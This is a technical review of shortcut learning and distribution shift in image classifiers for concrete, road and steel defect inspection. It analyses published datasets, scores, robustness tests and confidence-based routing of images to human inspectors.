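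Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss so that training prefers some solutions over others. Its simplest forms need no shortcut labels. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, did best on UrbanCars among methods trained without information about the shortcuts, with a drop of 36.1 points when both cues were misleading. This agrees with Puli and colleagues' finding that changing the loss can weaken a shortcut on the same data. But spectral decoupling made no difference to reliance on the carton watermark on ImageNet.

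*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines penalties on the weights of a linear model. Some of the model's inputs are concepts that experts know cause the outcome. The rest are features from a pre-trained network, an unsorted mixture of real causes and shortcuts. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. If a shortcut and a real cause coincide perfectly in the training data, the penalty is the same whichever one gets all the weight, so the model may end up using only the shortcut. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is lowest when the two share the weight equally. If the bench lamp and the crack had equal weight, a cracked casting on the darker conveyor would land exactly on the decision boundary.

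Hong and colleagues conclude that L2 penalties always shrink the weight on shortcuts, but also shrink the weight on real causes. They are right about real causes, but the claim about shortcuts looks too strong, because their argument shows shrinkage along certain combinations of features, not for each feature. Suppose that the outcome depends only on the crack, that brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with the crack, and that both have unit variance. Without a penalty, regression on ample data gives the crack a weight of 1 and brightness a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225, so the penalty makes the model rely on brightness when it otherwise would not.

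A further variant, causal regularisation, penalises each feature according to how unlikely it is to cause the outcome. This supplies the missing information, but somebody has to estimate those probabilities, and Hong and colleagues warn that poor estimates can still lead the model to rely on the shortcut.

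## Bridge damage classifiers tested on real inspection images

Researchers usually test these classifiers by training them on one collection of photographs, running them on another and measuring how far the score falls, because photographs of real bridges have no deliberately added shortcut to remove. In *dacl1k*, Flotzinger, Rösch and colleagues (2023) did this for concrete damage. Their test collection, also called dacl1k, has 1,474 photographs of real inspections from the files of authorities and engineering offices. The photographs vary in camera, angle, lighting and resolution.

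### Four public datasets

Each photograph has one or more of six labels: crack, spalling (concrete that has broken away), exposed reinforcement bars, rust, efflorescence (whitish salts that water leaves on the surface) and no damage. The classifiers learned these labels from four public datasets. Mundt, Majumder and colleagues introduced CODEBRIM, the most realistic of the four, in *Meta-learning Convolutional Neural Architectures for Multi-target Concrete Defect Classification* (2019). They photographed 30 bridges with four cameras, one of them on a drone, and cropped a rectangle around every defect. MCDS is smaller and covers similar damage. The other two, BCD and SDNET, have labels only for cracked and uncracked surfaces, and their pictures are taken from straight ahead at a standard distance. On SDNET, *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection*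 (2021) reports test accuracy above 95 per cent.

Mundt and colleagues kept all rectangles from one photograph in the same part of the split, so that nearly identical pictures would not appear in both the training and test sets. The same bridges can still appear in both. They considered splitting by bridge, but the damage types were spread too unevenly across bridges to balance the parts. A high score on CODEBRIM's held-out test set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would work on a bridge outside the dataset's 30.

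### From 70 per cent to 17

The main score in these tests is the exact match ratio, the share of images for which all six label decisions are right. A classifier that finds the spalling and the exposed bars in a picture but misses the rust gets no credit for that image. If the six decisions were independent and each was right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Flotzinger, Rösch and colleagues (2022) chose this score in *Building Inspection Toolkit* because averages over the labels overstate the performance of a classifier that is good at cracks, which are common and relatively easy to identify. They also report recall for each label, since engineers mainly want to know how much damage a classifier misses.

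The table shows the results for MobileNetV3-Large, a compact convolutional network, in per cent. The last three columns give recall on dacl1k.

| Trained on | Exact match, own test set | Exact match, dacl1k | Cracks | Exposed bars | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODEBRIM | 70.57 | 16.89 | 15.00 | 9.43 | 38.39 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS | 70.41 | 17.35 | 15.00 | 7.55 | 14.29 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, BCD | 81.52 | 17.35 | 12.50 | 5.66 | 16.07 |
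| All four | 77.84 | 16.44 | 21.25 | 1.89 | 7.14 |
| dacl1k only | 23.29 | 23.29 | 22.50 | 35.85 | 70.54 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, dacl1k | 49.22 | 27.85 | 31.25 | 41.51 | 74.11 |

Classifiers that scored 70 to 82 per cent on their own test sets scored 16 to 17 per cent on dacl1k. Adding two more public datasets, MCDS and BCD, to CODEBRIM raised the dacl1k score by less than half a point, although it raised the score on the classifier's own test set by 11 points, probably because BCD's plain crack pictures are easier to classify.

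That half-point difference is one image. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 219 photographs, 46 of which show no damage. A program that always answered "no damage" would get 46 exact matches, or 21 per cent, more than any of the four classifiers trained on public data. The CODEBRIM classifier got 37 exact matches, and as many as 34 of those may have been photographs of undamaged concrete.

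Recall matters more to an inspector. The CODEBRIM classifier found exposed bars in 5 of the 53 pictures that showed them, or about 9 per cent. In *Building Inspection Toolkit*, a network with the same design and training strategy found 89 per cent of exposed bars and 79 per cent of cracks on CODEBRIM's own test images. The classifier trained on all four datasets found bars in only one picture. About 86 per cent of its source images came from BCD and SDNET, which have no labels for bars or rust, so both were rare in its training data.

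### How much of the gap is a harder task?

A classifier trained on dacl1k's own training images and tested on other images from the same collection reached only 23.29 per cent (fifth row of the table). It classified 14 more images correctly than the CODEBRIM classifier, so most of the fall from 71 to 17 per cent remains even when the training and test images come from the same source.

dacl1k is harder for several reasons. Its photographs are whole scenes, while CODEBRIM's rectangles fit closely around the damage. The damaged pictures in the test set have almost two and a half labels each on average, and one mistake spoils the match. The software also shrank every picture to 224 pixels a side, which for a typical dacl1k photograph means a reduction of about four times or more, so a crack three pixels wide ends up less than one pixel wide. Even the people who labelled the pictures initially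 overlooked many cracks under efflorescence stains.

A classifier could score higher than the control's 23 per cent on this kind of picture, because dacl1k supplied only about a thousand training images, compared with CODEBRIM's 7,729 samples. Adding CODEBRIM and MCDS to the dacl1k images raised the score to 27.85 per cent. The 14-image figure therefore probably understates how much performance is lost by training on other datasets.

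The effect of the training set also varied widely between labels. Training on dacl1k instead of CODEBRIM raised recall on cracks from 15 to 22.5 per cent, a gain of six pictures out of 80, so the classifier was bad at cracks with either training set. Recall rose from 9 to 36 per cent on exposed bars and from 38 to 71 per cent on rust, with far fewer training images. For those two labels, the network had clearly learned something from CODEBRIM that did not carry over. It may have learned a shortcut, or bars and rust may look different in a close-up.

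### A shortcut in the shape of the crop

Flotzinger and colleagues point to the shape of the cropped image as one possible proxy. CODEBRIM's rectangular crops follow the outline of the damage, so long, thin ones often show a crack or, next most commonly, a long exposed bar. A classifier could use that shape to identify the damage. The photographs in dacl1k are uncropped, so their shape is no guide to the damage they show.

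Mundt and colleagues partly guarded against classifiers using a rectangle's shape as a cue. They cut rectangles of undamaged background in roughly the same sizes and proportions as the defect rectangles, so a long shape does not by itself indicate damage. But they matched the background to all the defects taken together. A long rectangle that contains damage is still more likely to show a crack than spalling.

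The network only accepts squares, so whether it can use an image's original shape depends on the software that prepares the image. If the software squeezes a long rectangle into a square, the concrete's texture is stretched in one direction, which still reveals the original shape. If it cuts a square from the middle, the shape is lost, but the damage still fills the frame, which it seldom does in an inspector's photograph. One could test whether the classifier relies on shape by cutting the same cracks out again in square frames and checking whether it still finds them. *dacl1k* has no such test, and mentions shortcuts only as one possible reason for the low scores.

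### Features that group images by dataset

Flotzinger and colleagues examined the internal features of their best classifier. Shortly before its output, the network represents each image as 960 numbers. They took 330 images from each of the five datasets and plotted them with t-SNE, which places images with similar numbers close together on a two-dimensional map. If the numbers had mainly reflected damage, cracks from every dataset should have appeared close together.

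The images mostly grouped by dataset. SDNET formed its own cluster, with cracked and uncracked surfaces mixed together, and dacl1k formed another. CODEBRIM and MCDS shared a third, with no clear division by damage type. Only BCD split into cracked and undamaged pictures. Flotzinger and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly learned to tell datasets apart rather than to recognize what the images showed.

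The grouping in the map does not prove that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The datasets differ in framing, distance and sharpness, and a network can represent such differences without its answers depending on them. The same classifier also got every label right on about 75 per cent of the test images from its own mixture of sources, which it could hardly have done by recognising the dataset alone. The map comes without a numerical measure of how well the groups separate, and its layout depends on the settings chosen.

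Still, merging datasets makes a picture's source a shortcut for predicting its labels. No BCD picture has a label for spalling, efflorescence, rust or exposed bars, so a network that recognises a BCD picture can get four of the six labels right without detecting any damage. Reliance on this shortcut would also explain why adding public datasets raised scores on their own test sets but not on dacl1k. The map cannot show, however, that the network's answers depended on the source.

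### Stronger augmentation and higher resolution

The best score on dacl1k was 32.42 per cent, or 71 of 219 images. Flotzinger and colleagues trained that classifier on CODEBRIM, MCDS, BCD and dacl1k, and changed several things at once. They used TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration at a random strength to each image, and Random Erasing, which occasionally overwrites a rectangle with random values. They raised the training resolution from 224 to 512 pixels and the test resolution to 624. They also oversampled images with rare labels, so that these appeared more often in training.

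Their appendix makes it possible to separate some of these effects. The table gives the exact match ratio on dacl1k without oversampling, with the same resolution in training and testing. Basic augmentation consists mainly of flips and rotations. Custom augmentation is TrivialAugment without the alterations they judged unhelpful for concrete.

| Trained on | Pixels | Basic | TrivialAugment | Custom |
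|---|---|---|---|---|
| dacl1k only | 224 | 25.11 | 24.66 | 23.74 |
| dacl1k only | 512 | 31.05 | 30.14 | 23.74 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, dacl1k | 224 | 23.29 | 25.57 | 26.03 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, dacl1k | 512 | 28.31 | 28.77 | 29.68 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, BCD, dacl1k | 224 | 22.83 | 25.11 | 24.66 |
| CODEBRIM, MCDS, BCD, dacl1k | 512 | 24.66 | 28.77 | 28.31 |

Resolution had the more consistent effect. With basic augmentation on dacl1k alone, higher resolution produced 13 more exact matches and raised recall on cracks from 27.5 to 40 per cent, as expected if shrinking the images had been erasing cracks. Stronger augmentation lowered the scores of classifiers trained on dacl1k alone by one to 16 images and raised the scores of those trained on merged data by one to nine. This pattern may be real, but most of the differences are small. Oversampling lowered the score in six of the nine comparisons at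 512 pixels.

The final gain, to 32.42 per cent, came from raising the test resolution from 512 to 624 pixels, which increased the winning classifier's matches from 62 images to 71. Flotzinger and colleagues tried ten test sizes and seem to have picked the best by its score on the test images, so part of the gain is probably luck, as in regressional Goodhart. A classifier trained on dacl1k alone, with basic augmentation, came within two images of the record.

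These runs don't show how augmentation affects a classifier trained on public data and then used on a real inspection, because they all included dacl1k images in training. There is little reason to expect it to help much, since the biggest difference between the datasets is that CODEBRIM has tight crops while dacl1k has whole scenes, and none of the alterations turns a close-up into a small patch of damage on a large wall. Even the best classifier missed 64 per cent of the cracks and half of the efflorescence, and Flotzinger and colleagues call it insufficient for practical use.

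### Thin cracks and wide cracks

It is easier to identify what changed between datasets when cracks are the only defect. In *KrakN* (2020), Żarski, Wójcik and Miszczak trained a classifier on a public set of 40,000 pictures of concrete, half of which show cracks. It reached 0.99 for both accuracy and recall on other pictures from the set, but accuracy fell to 0.77 on their own images, where the cracks are under 0.2 millimetres wide. The public set is easy to classify. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) reports 0.999 for a standard network on it, and describes cracks that run right across the picture with no other significant features around them.

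Recall fell only to 0.91. If about half of the test squares were cracked, as in their field test, the two figures imply that the classifier called roughly 37 per cent of the sound squares cracked. Most of the errors would then be false alarms. A higher threshold might have prevented some of them, but the classifier would have missed more cracks. *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023) cites a similar case, in which a crack detector produced many false positives when moved to images of narrow cracks.

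Żarski and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, and the classifier trained on a narrow dataset did better than one might expect. They trained it on photographs of a single heavily cracked bridge pillar, all from one camera. Its accuracy and recall were both 0.93 on thin cracks in other surfaces, photographed with other cameras and in other light, and both 0.81 on the public set, which has wider cracks. The change in the cracks themselves seems to have lowered performance more than the change of structure, surface and camera, although the public set surely differs in other ways too. Distribution shift can explain this without a shortcut, because the core feature itself looked different.

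The reported losses were much larger for two rival networks, but one of these fell to 0.26 accuracy, well below chance if the classes were balanced. That looks more like a mismatch in how its output was scored than a failure to recognise cracks.

### Concrete joints taken for cracks

The errors in the next case show what the networks had learned. In *NHA12D*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 80 images from survey vehicles on the A12, a trunk road in England, half of concrete and half of asphalt. They trained three networks to mark crack pixels, using a merged collection of 11,220 images, most from public crack datasets. They augmented the training images with rotations to any angle, flips and random changes in lighting.

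All three networks marked the joints between concrete slabs as cracks. On concrete seen from above, DeepCrack found 96 per cent of the crack pixels, but only 22 per cent of the pixels it marked were cracks. The best of the three, a U-Net with a VGG-16 encoder, found 92 per cent of the crack pixels, and 51 per cent of the pixels it marked were cracks. Huang and colleagues explain that the training images included very few concrete roads with both joints and cracks, so the networks could not learn to tell them apart.

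Low precision alone would be weak evidence, because precision also falls when cracks are rarer. Cracks cover 4.66 per cent of the pixels in the cracked training images, but only 0.40 per cent in the A12 images. A network with 90 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision on the training images would fall to about 42 per cent precision on the A12 images, even if it treated cracks and sound road exactly as before. The location of the false alarms makes the case persuasive, because the networks responded to joints, which are dark lines with no crack in them, as they would to cracks.

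This failure is not quite a shortcut, because the dark line is part of the crack and therefore a core feature. But the networks' rule was too loose to exclude other dark lines, such as joints. Augmentation could not correct this, because rotating or brightening a picture of cracked asphalt never produces a joint. Rotation may even have removed a useful clue, since joints run straight along or across the lane and cracks usually don't. An augmentation that drew joints onto the training images and labelled them as sound would have supplied the missing examples.

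### Crack detection on unseen datasets since 2025

Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Deep Learning for Crack Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the pixels each model marked as crack with the true crack pixels, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A U-Net with a ResNet encoder scored 0.73 on DeepCrack, an image set distinct from the network above, after training on it, and 0.44 after training on a large merged collection that excluded it. CrackSAM, which builds on a general segmentation model trained on 11 million images, scored 0.75 and 0.50 in the same two tests. On 3DCrack, a set of laser scans in which grey levels represent height, the U-Net scored 0.70 when it had trained on the set and 0.28 when it had not, while CrackSAM scored 0.60 and 0.30.

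Zhang and colleagues then added the training images of both sets to the merged collection. The scores recovered, but were no better than after training on each set alone. Merging had not improved results on dacl1k either, unless the merged data included real inspection images. More sources add variety, but the network also has to handle their different camera distances, surfaces and definitions of a crack.

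Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *CrackSegFlow* finds that models score much lower on other datasets than on the one they were trained on, even with the best choice of training set, and that artificial training images help more in tests across datasets than in tests within one. *Rethinking Efficient Crack Segmentation with Task-Aligned Structural-Directional Modeling* trains a network called RIFT on one of four crack datasets at a time and tests it on the others. RIFT transfers better than earlier networks in most pairings, and the paper concludes that it does not merely overfit the visual patterns of one dataset. Better transfer makes that more plausible, but the four datasets could share a shortcut, just as web collections shared the carton watermark.

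The test data has improved more clearly than the scores. *dacl10k* (2023) followed dacl1k with 9,920 images from more than 100 bridges. *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) trains on about 22,000 images from a collection that merges more than 20 datasets, and also tests on three other datasets not used in training. Testing on separate datasets better approximates use on an unseen bridge than testing on a random split of one collection.

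## Steel defect classifiers tested on degraded images

The bridge results were hard to interpret because a second collection differs from the first in camera, surface, framing and defects all at once. Degrading a classifier's own held-out images avoids this problem, since the researcher knows what changed and by how much. Much of this work uses the NEU Surface Defect Database of steel images, on which classifiers have scored close to 100 per cent for more than a decade.

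### What a near-perfect score on NEU shows

*NEU surface defect database*, by Song and Yan, contains 1,800 greyscale images of 200 × 200 pixels, with 300 for each of six defect types: rolled-in scale, patches, crazing (a web of fine cracks), pitted surface, inclusion and scratches. Grey levels vary within each type because the lighting and material changed, and some types look alike.

*Recognition Of Surface Defects On Steel Sheet Using Transfer Learning* (Fu, Zhu and Li, 2019) lists 98.93 per cent accuracy on the NEU dataset for a 2013 method by Song and Yan that relied on hand-designed texture measurements, and 99.1 per cent for its own neural network. In *Modeling & Evaluating the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues, 2023), the best of ten networks reached 98.37 per cent. But NEU has no official test set, so researchers make their own splits, and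 Carvalho and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare such scores objectively.

These scores show that a network can tell the six defect types apart in images from this collection, which helps a mill diagnose production problems. They don't measure how many defects a classifier would miss, because NEU has no images of defect-free steel. A classifier trained on it can output only the six defect types, so it would assign one even to a flawless sheet.

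A random split can also inflate the score. A mill photographs a moving strip, so two pictures from the same production run may show nearly the same surface under the same lamp. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can classify the second because it has memorised the first. Memorisation would then raise the score on a test meant to detect it. With 70 per cent of the images in training, a test picture's only near-duplicate has a 70 per cent chance of being in the training set. If the picture has four near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is there exceeds 99 per cent.

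*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) measured near-duplication between training and test images in a set of photographs of data-centre hardware, which includes some ready-made altered copies. After a random split, 75 per cent of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split reduced this to zero. *VISION Datasets* (2023), a set of inspection benchmarks, similarly keeps images of the same product unit together where the file names record a serial number. Researchers tried and failed to reconstruct the production groups in NEU, and it is unclear how much near-duplicates contribute to its scores.

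Augmentation can also create duplicates. Chaudhry and colleagues write in one place that they split the images after augmentation, and in another that they augmented only the training images. If they split the images after augmentation, the training set may have included altered copies of test images.

The same defect name can refer to different things in different datasets. *SteelDefectX* (2026), which merges NEU with three other steel datasets, had to rename several classes. In one of those three, "inclusion" refers to a visibly different defect caused by slag, and scratches are dark, while NEU's are bright. A classifier that had learned exactly what a scratch looks like in NEU could therefore fail on that dataset without having used any shortcut.

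### From 99 per cent to 34

In *RobustDefect-LLM* (August 2026), Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya tested an NEU classifier on degraded images as part of a larger inspection system. Their download was missing one scratch image, so they split the remaining 1,799 images into 1,259 for training, 270 for choosing between models and 270 for the final test.

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all their weights on the steel images. They augmented the images with random horizontal flips, small rotations and changes in brightness and contrast. MobileNetV3-Large, the design that scored so badly on dacl1k, classified 268 of the 270 test images correctly, or 99.26 per cent. DenseNet121 reached 98.89 per cent, EfficientNet-B0 95.19 and ResNet50 79.63. The top two differ by only one image, and each network was trained only once, so another run could easily reverse their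 order.

They then degraded the test images for MobileNetV3-Large at three intensities. At each intensity, their program could blur an image, multiply its brightness by a random factor, and add random noise to its pixels. Each alteration had an independent probability of 0.70, so about 34 per cent of images would have received all three and fewer than 3 per cent none. In the table, noise is the standard deviation on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

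| Intensity | Blur radius (pixels) | Brightness factor | Noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | none | none | none | 99.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 0.06 | 87.78 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 0.12 | 38.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.64 to 1.36 | 0.18 | 33.70 |

Guessing would give 16.7 per cent accuracy. Of the three alterations tested (brightness, blur and noise), training had varied only brightness. This network's jitter setting was 0.10, so training multiplied brightness by factors between 0.90 and 1.10. Those factors cover 83 per cent of the test's brightness range at the mildest intensity, 42 per cent at the middle one and 28 per cent at the strongest. Training also used flips and rotations, which the test did not include.

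It is impossible to tell whether the brightness jitter helped, because no comparison network was trained without it and no test changed brightness alone. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor is also a poor imitation of moving a lamp, which changes shadows and reflections too.

### Which alteration did the damage?

Noise is the most likely cause of the collapse. The program left about 30 per cent of the images without noise at every intensity. If the network classified all of those correctly and gave every noisy image the same label, its accuracy would be 0.30 + 0.70/6, or 41.7 per cent, close to the 38.5 per cent it scored at the middle intensity.

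At the middle intensity, precision averaged 73.5 per cent across the six types and recall 38.5 per cent, which is consistent with this account. Precision can exceed recall in this way when a network uses one label far too often and the others rarely but mostly correctly. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya also infer that the damage was uneven across types. But the same calculation works for blur, which the program applied with the same probability, so only testing each alteration separately could settle the question.

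Earlier tests on NEU did add noise alone, with its strength given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where lower means noisier. At 20 decibels, the mean squared noise is one hundredth of the mean squared pixel value. For a medium-grey image, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.05, slightly less than the mildest noise in the 2026 study.

*A multi-scale pooling convolutional neural network for accurate steel surface defects classification* trained several networks on clean NEU images without augmentation and tested them on noisy images at 20 decibels. SqueezeNet, a small standard network, fell from 99.7 to 82.9 per cent accuracy. The paper's proposed network, which adds a module to SqueezeNet for combining features at several scales, fell from 100 to 94.6 per cent. The two differed by one image out of 360 on the clean held-out set, so accuracy there was almost no help in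 predicting which would handle noise better.

Gyimah, Girma and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Completed Local Binary Pattern (RCLBP) for Surface Defect Detection*, ran a similar test on classifiers that use hand-designed texture features. At 20 decibels, some of these classifiers had a recall of 0.17 and a precision of 0.03, averaged over the six types. A classifier that gives every image the same label would have the same scores. Noise alone can therefore produce the kind of collapse described above, at least in simpler classifiers.

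### Sensitivity to image quality is not a shortcut

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya call their experiment a stress test and make no claim about shortcuts. Their accuracy figures would not support such a claim, because the alterations affect the defect as well as the rest of the image. Blur can erase the fine cracks of crazing. At the strongest intensity, the noise had a standard deviation of 46 grey levels out of 255, enough to hide a faint inclusion. No people were tested on the degraded images, so some of the lost accuracy may come from images that a human inspector couldn't classify either.

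In tests by Gyimah and colleagues, noise that they say hardly affects the appearance of the defects lowered the F1 of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 0.88 to 0.48. The signal-to-noise ratio was 50 decibels, which on a medium-grey image means noise of less than half a grey level. The classifier's features record, for each pixel, which surrounding pixels are at least as bright, and in smooth areas a tiny amount of noise is probably enough to change them. Filtering out the noise first and using a more detailed version of the features kept the F1 at 0.98.

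That result proves that the classifier depended on something fragile that people don't need in order to recognise the defect. That may not have been a shortcut, because the comparisons between pixels also describe the defect's texture. A test for a shortcut would have to change something outside the defect, for instance by pasting a scratch onto the background of a pitted surface.

Fu and colleagues worried that, with only ten NEU training images per defect type, all the images of one type might happen to be dim or show the defect in the same place, and that the network would learn to use this as a shortcut. So they tried several augmentations on a network that was 66.7 per cent accurate without any. Brightened copies raised its accuracy to 71.9 per cent, flips to 80.5, rotations to 82.4 and all of these together to 86.7. They concluded that the position of a defect misleads the network more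 easily than brightness does.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, though, because flips and rotations also show the network scratches in new directions, which is useful information about the defect. A coincidence among ten images is also a milder problem than the bench lamp in the imaginary factory, because it may not recur in the rest of the collection. The held-out test can therefore expose it, which is why the improvement showed up in test accuracy.

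In the same study, adding mild noise of 30 decibels to the ten training images per type raised the best accuracy from 92.1 to 96.0 per cent. Fu and colleagues argue that networks can adapt to noise when trained on it. It would therefore be sensible to add noise and blur to the 2026 training recipe, particularly since *A deep-learning-based approach for fast and robust steel surface defects classification* (2019) had already used a test set with uneven lighting, camera noise and motion blur.

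In the multi-scale pooling study, the heat maps for SqueezeNet missed the defect area in examples of crazing, pitted surface and rolled-in scale. These maps only hint at what the network relied on, because the examples came from the noisy test images and don't show what it used on clean ones.

### Sending uncertain images to a person

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's system sends uncertain cases to a human inspector. The softmax function turns the network's six outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the system uses the largest as its confidence. It sends an image to the inspector if the confidence is below 0.90 or less than 0.10 above the second-largest number.

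The second condition is redundant. If the largest number is at least 0.90, the second-largest is at most 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80. With these thresholds, the condition cannot add cases on any set of images, which explains why the study reports that it added none on its test images.

For the remaining images, a fixed table assigns an action to each type of defect. The system accepts scratches, sends crazing, inclusions and pitted surfaces for rework, and rejects patches and rolled-in scale. The worst error would thus be for the network to confidently mistake a serious defect for a scratch.

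On the clean test set, this rule sent 237 of the 270 images to a person and left 33, or 12.22 per cent, for automatic decision. (The review share of 87.78 per cent equals the accuracy under mild degradation only by coincidence.)

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Handled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 12 | person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 223 | person |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 33 | system |

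Both of the network's errors went to review. All 33 automatic decisions were correct, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval for their accuracy extends down to 89.43 per cent. An inspector also still has to look at seven images in eight, so the system saves little work.

The rule was so cautious because the network was underconfident. Its average confidence on these images was about 80 per cent, while its accuracy was 99 per cent. With a threshold of 0.60, the system would have classified 256 images automatically without error. Picking that threshold now would mean tuning on the test set, and Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya rightly recommend setting new thresholds on images from the factory that will use the system.

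### Why the threshold may fail on new images

The review rule would be most valuable on degraded images, but the study reports the rule's performance only on clean ones. The network made two errors on clean images, 33 at the mildest degradation and 179 at the strongest. It is unknown how many of the errors on degraded images had a confidence of 0.90 or more.

A confidence threshold works if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, which may be true in one image collection but not in another. Softmax compares the six outputs only with each other, so high confidence means that one defect type scored well above the other five, even if the image looks like none of them. If the other five outputs are equal, a lead of 3.81 is enough for a confidence of 0.90. Noise that resembles the texture of one defect type could produce such a lead, and the system would then act on a wrong answer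 without calling anyone.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective classifiers, which may decline to answer, on artificial data and on cancer-detection images from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same experiments and adds everyday photographs corrupted at five levels of severity. As the shift from the training data grew, the models became worse at separating easy images from hard ones when deciding whether to answer, and they became "over-confidently wrong".

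The usual correction for poor confidence values is temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by one number chosen on held-out images. This could fix the steel classifier's underconfidence on clean images. But it largely preserves the ranking of images by confidence, and in those experiments it did not help the models separate right answers from wrong ones.

Statistical guarantees have the same limit. Some methods choose a threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among automatic decisions stays below a set value. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses one and explicitly restricts its guarantee to new images drawn from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Images from a factory camera that has since gone out of focus don't meet that condition.

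Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya recommend checking image quality, which could catch some of these cases before classification. A program could measure each image's sharpness, brightness and noise, and send any image outside the range of the training images to a person. This would catch the effects of a dirty lens, but not a sharp, well-lit photograph of flawless steel, which the classifier would still have to label as one of six defects.

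## Defect detectors that relied on image-resizing artefacts

Unlike the steel classifiers, which lost accuracy when their images got worse, the defect detectors that Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* failed when their images got better. The detectors were trained only on images of defect-free parts from the MVTec Anomaly Detection dataset. The only later change was to the software that shrinks each photograph before the detector scores it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, reports in its announcement *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study.

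Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for unintentional gestures by his trainer or other people. Researchers use his name for models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons.

### How the two detectors score an image

D2Neighbors, the simpler of the two detectors, has no neural network. It stores the good images and measures how far a new image is from them, pixel by pixel:

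1. It shrinks the new image x to 224 × 224 pixels and scales the colour values to lie between −1 and 1.
2. For each stored good image uⱼ, it subtracts one image from the other, squares the difference at every pixel and adds up the squares. This gives a distance dⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖².
3. It combines the N distances into a soft minimum, −(1/γ) log[(1/N) Σ exp(−γdⱼ)].
4. It calls the part defective if the result is above a threshold.

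The soft minimum lies between the smallest distance and the average distance, and a larger γ moves it closer to the smallest. For distances of 10, 12 and 30 and a γ of 1, the soft minimum is 10.97 and the average is 17.3. Kauffmann and colleagues chose γ so that about a quarter of the stored images had a real influence on the score.

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which compares small patches instead of whole images, and reported an AUROC of up to 99.6 per cent on MVTec. PatchCore passes each defect-free image through a network already trained on ImageNet, without training the network further. It describes each patch by numbers from two middle layers, averaged over neighbouring positions. It does not use the last layers because they are too specialised in ImageNet's classes.

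An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 784 patches, so a few hundred good images give about 200,000. PatchCore stores a selection of these in a memory bank, which it builds by repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen, so that every type of normal patch has a close match in the bank. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest patch in the bank, and the largest distance determines the image's score. One unusual patch is therefore enough for PatchCore to flag an image as defective, whereas D2Neighbors adds up differences across the whole image.

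PatchCore is still a common baseline. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a version that averages the distances to the nine nearest patches, so a single unrepresentative patch in the memory bank has less effect.

### Dividing a score among pixels and frequencies

D2Neighbors did surprisingly well for a crude method, with an F1 of about 0.9 or more on five of MVTec's 15 categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. To find out what produced those scores, Kauffmann and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a model's output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the output.

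For D2Neighbors, the first step divides the score among the stored good images, with the nearest ones getting the most. The second step divides each stored image's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. If the new image differs from a stored one at only two pixels, by 3 and 4 units, the squares are 9 and 16, so those pixels get 36 and 64 per cent of that stored image's share. Plotting the pixels' shares over the picture gives a heat map.

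The same rule can be used to divide the score among frequencies. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns and leaves squared distances unchanged, so each pattern's share of the score is proportional to its squared difference. Kauffmann and colleagues also combined the divisions by location and by frequency, which showed where in the picture each band of frequencies added to the score.

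Most of the score came from pixels on the defect, but a significant part came from irrelevant background, mostly from high-frequency detail. The defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies. The fine detail that raised the score included the rim of the bottle, the print on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes in the wood and the individual bristles of the toothbrush, none of which normally indicates a defect.

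### A change of resizing software

A heat map alone does not show that any decision depended on this detail, so Kauffmann and colleagues removed it. They had originally shrunk the photographs by nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one original pixel for each new pixel and discards the rest. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 pixels a side to 224 this way keeps about one pixel in 20 and turns fine texture into speckle. For the second test they used antialiased resizing, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the original pixels around it, but the stored good images kept their speckle.

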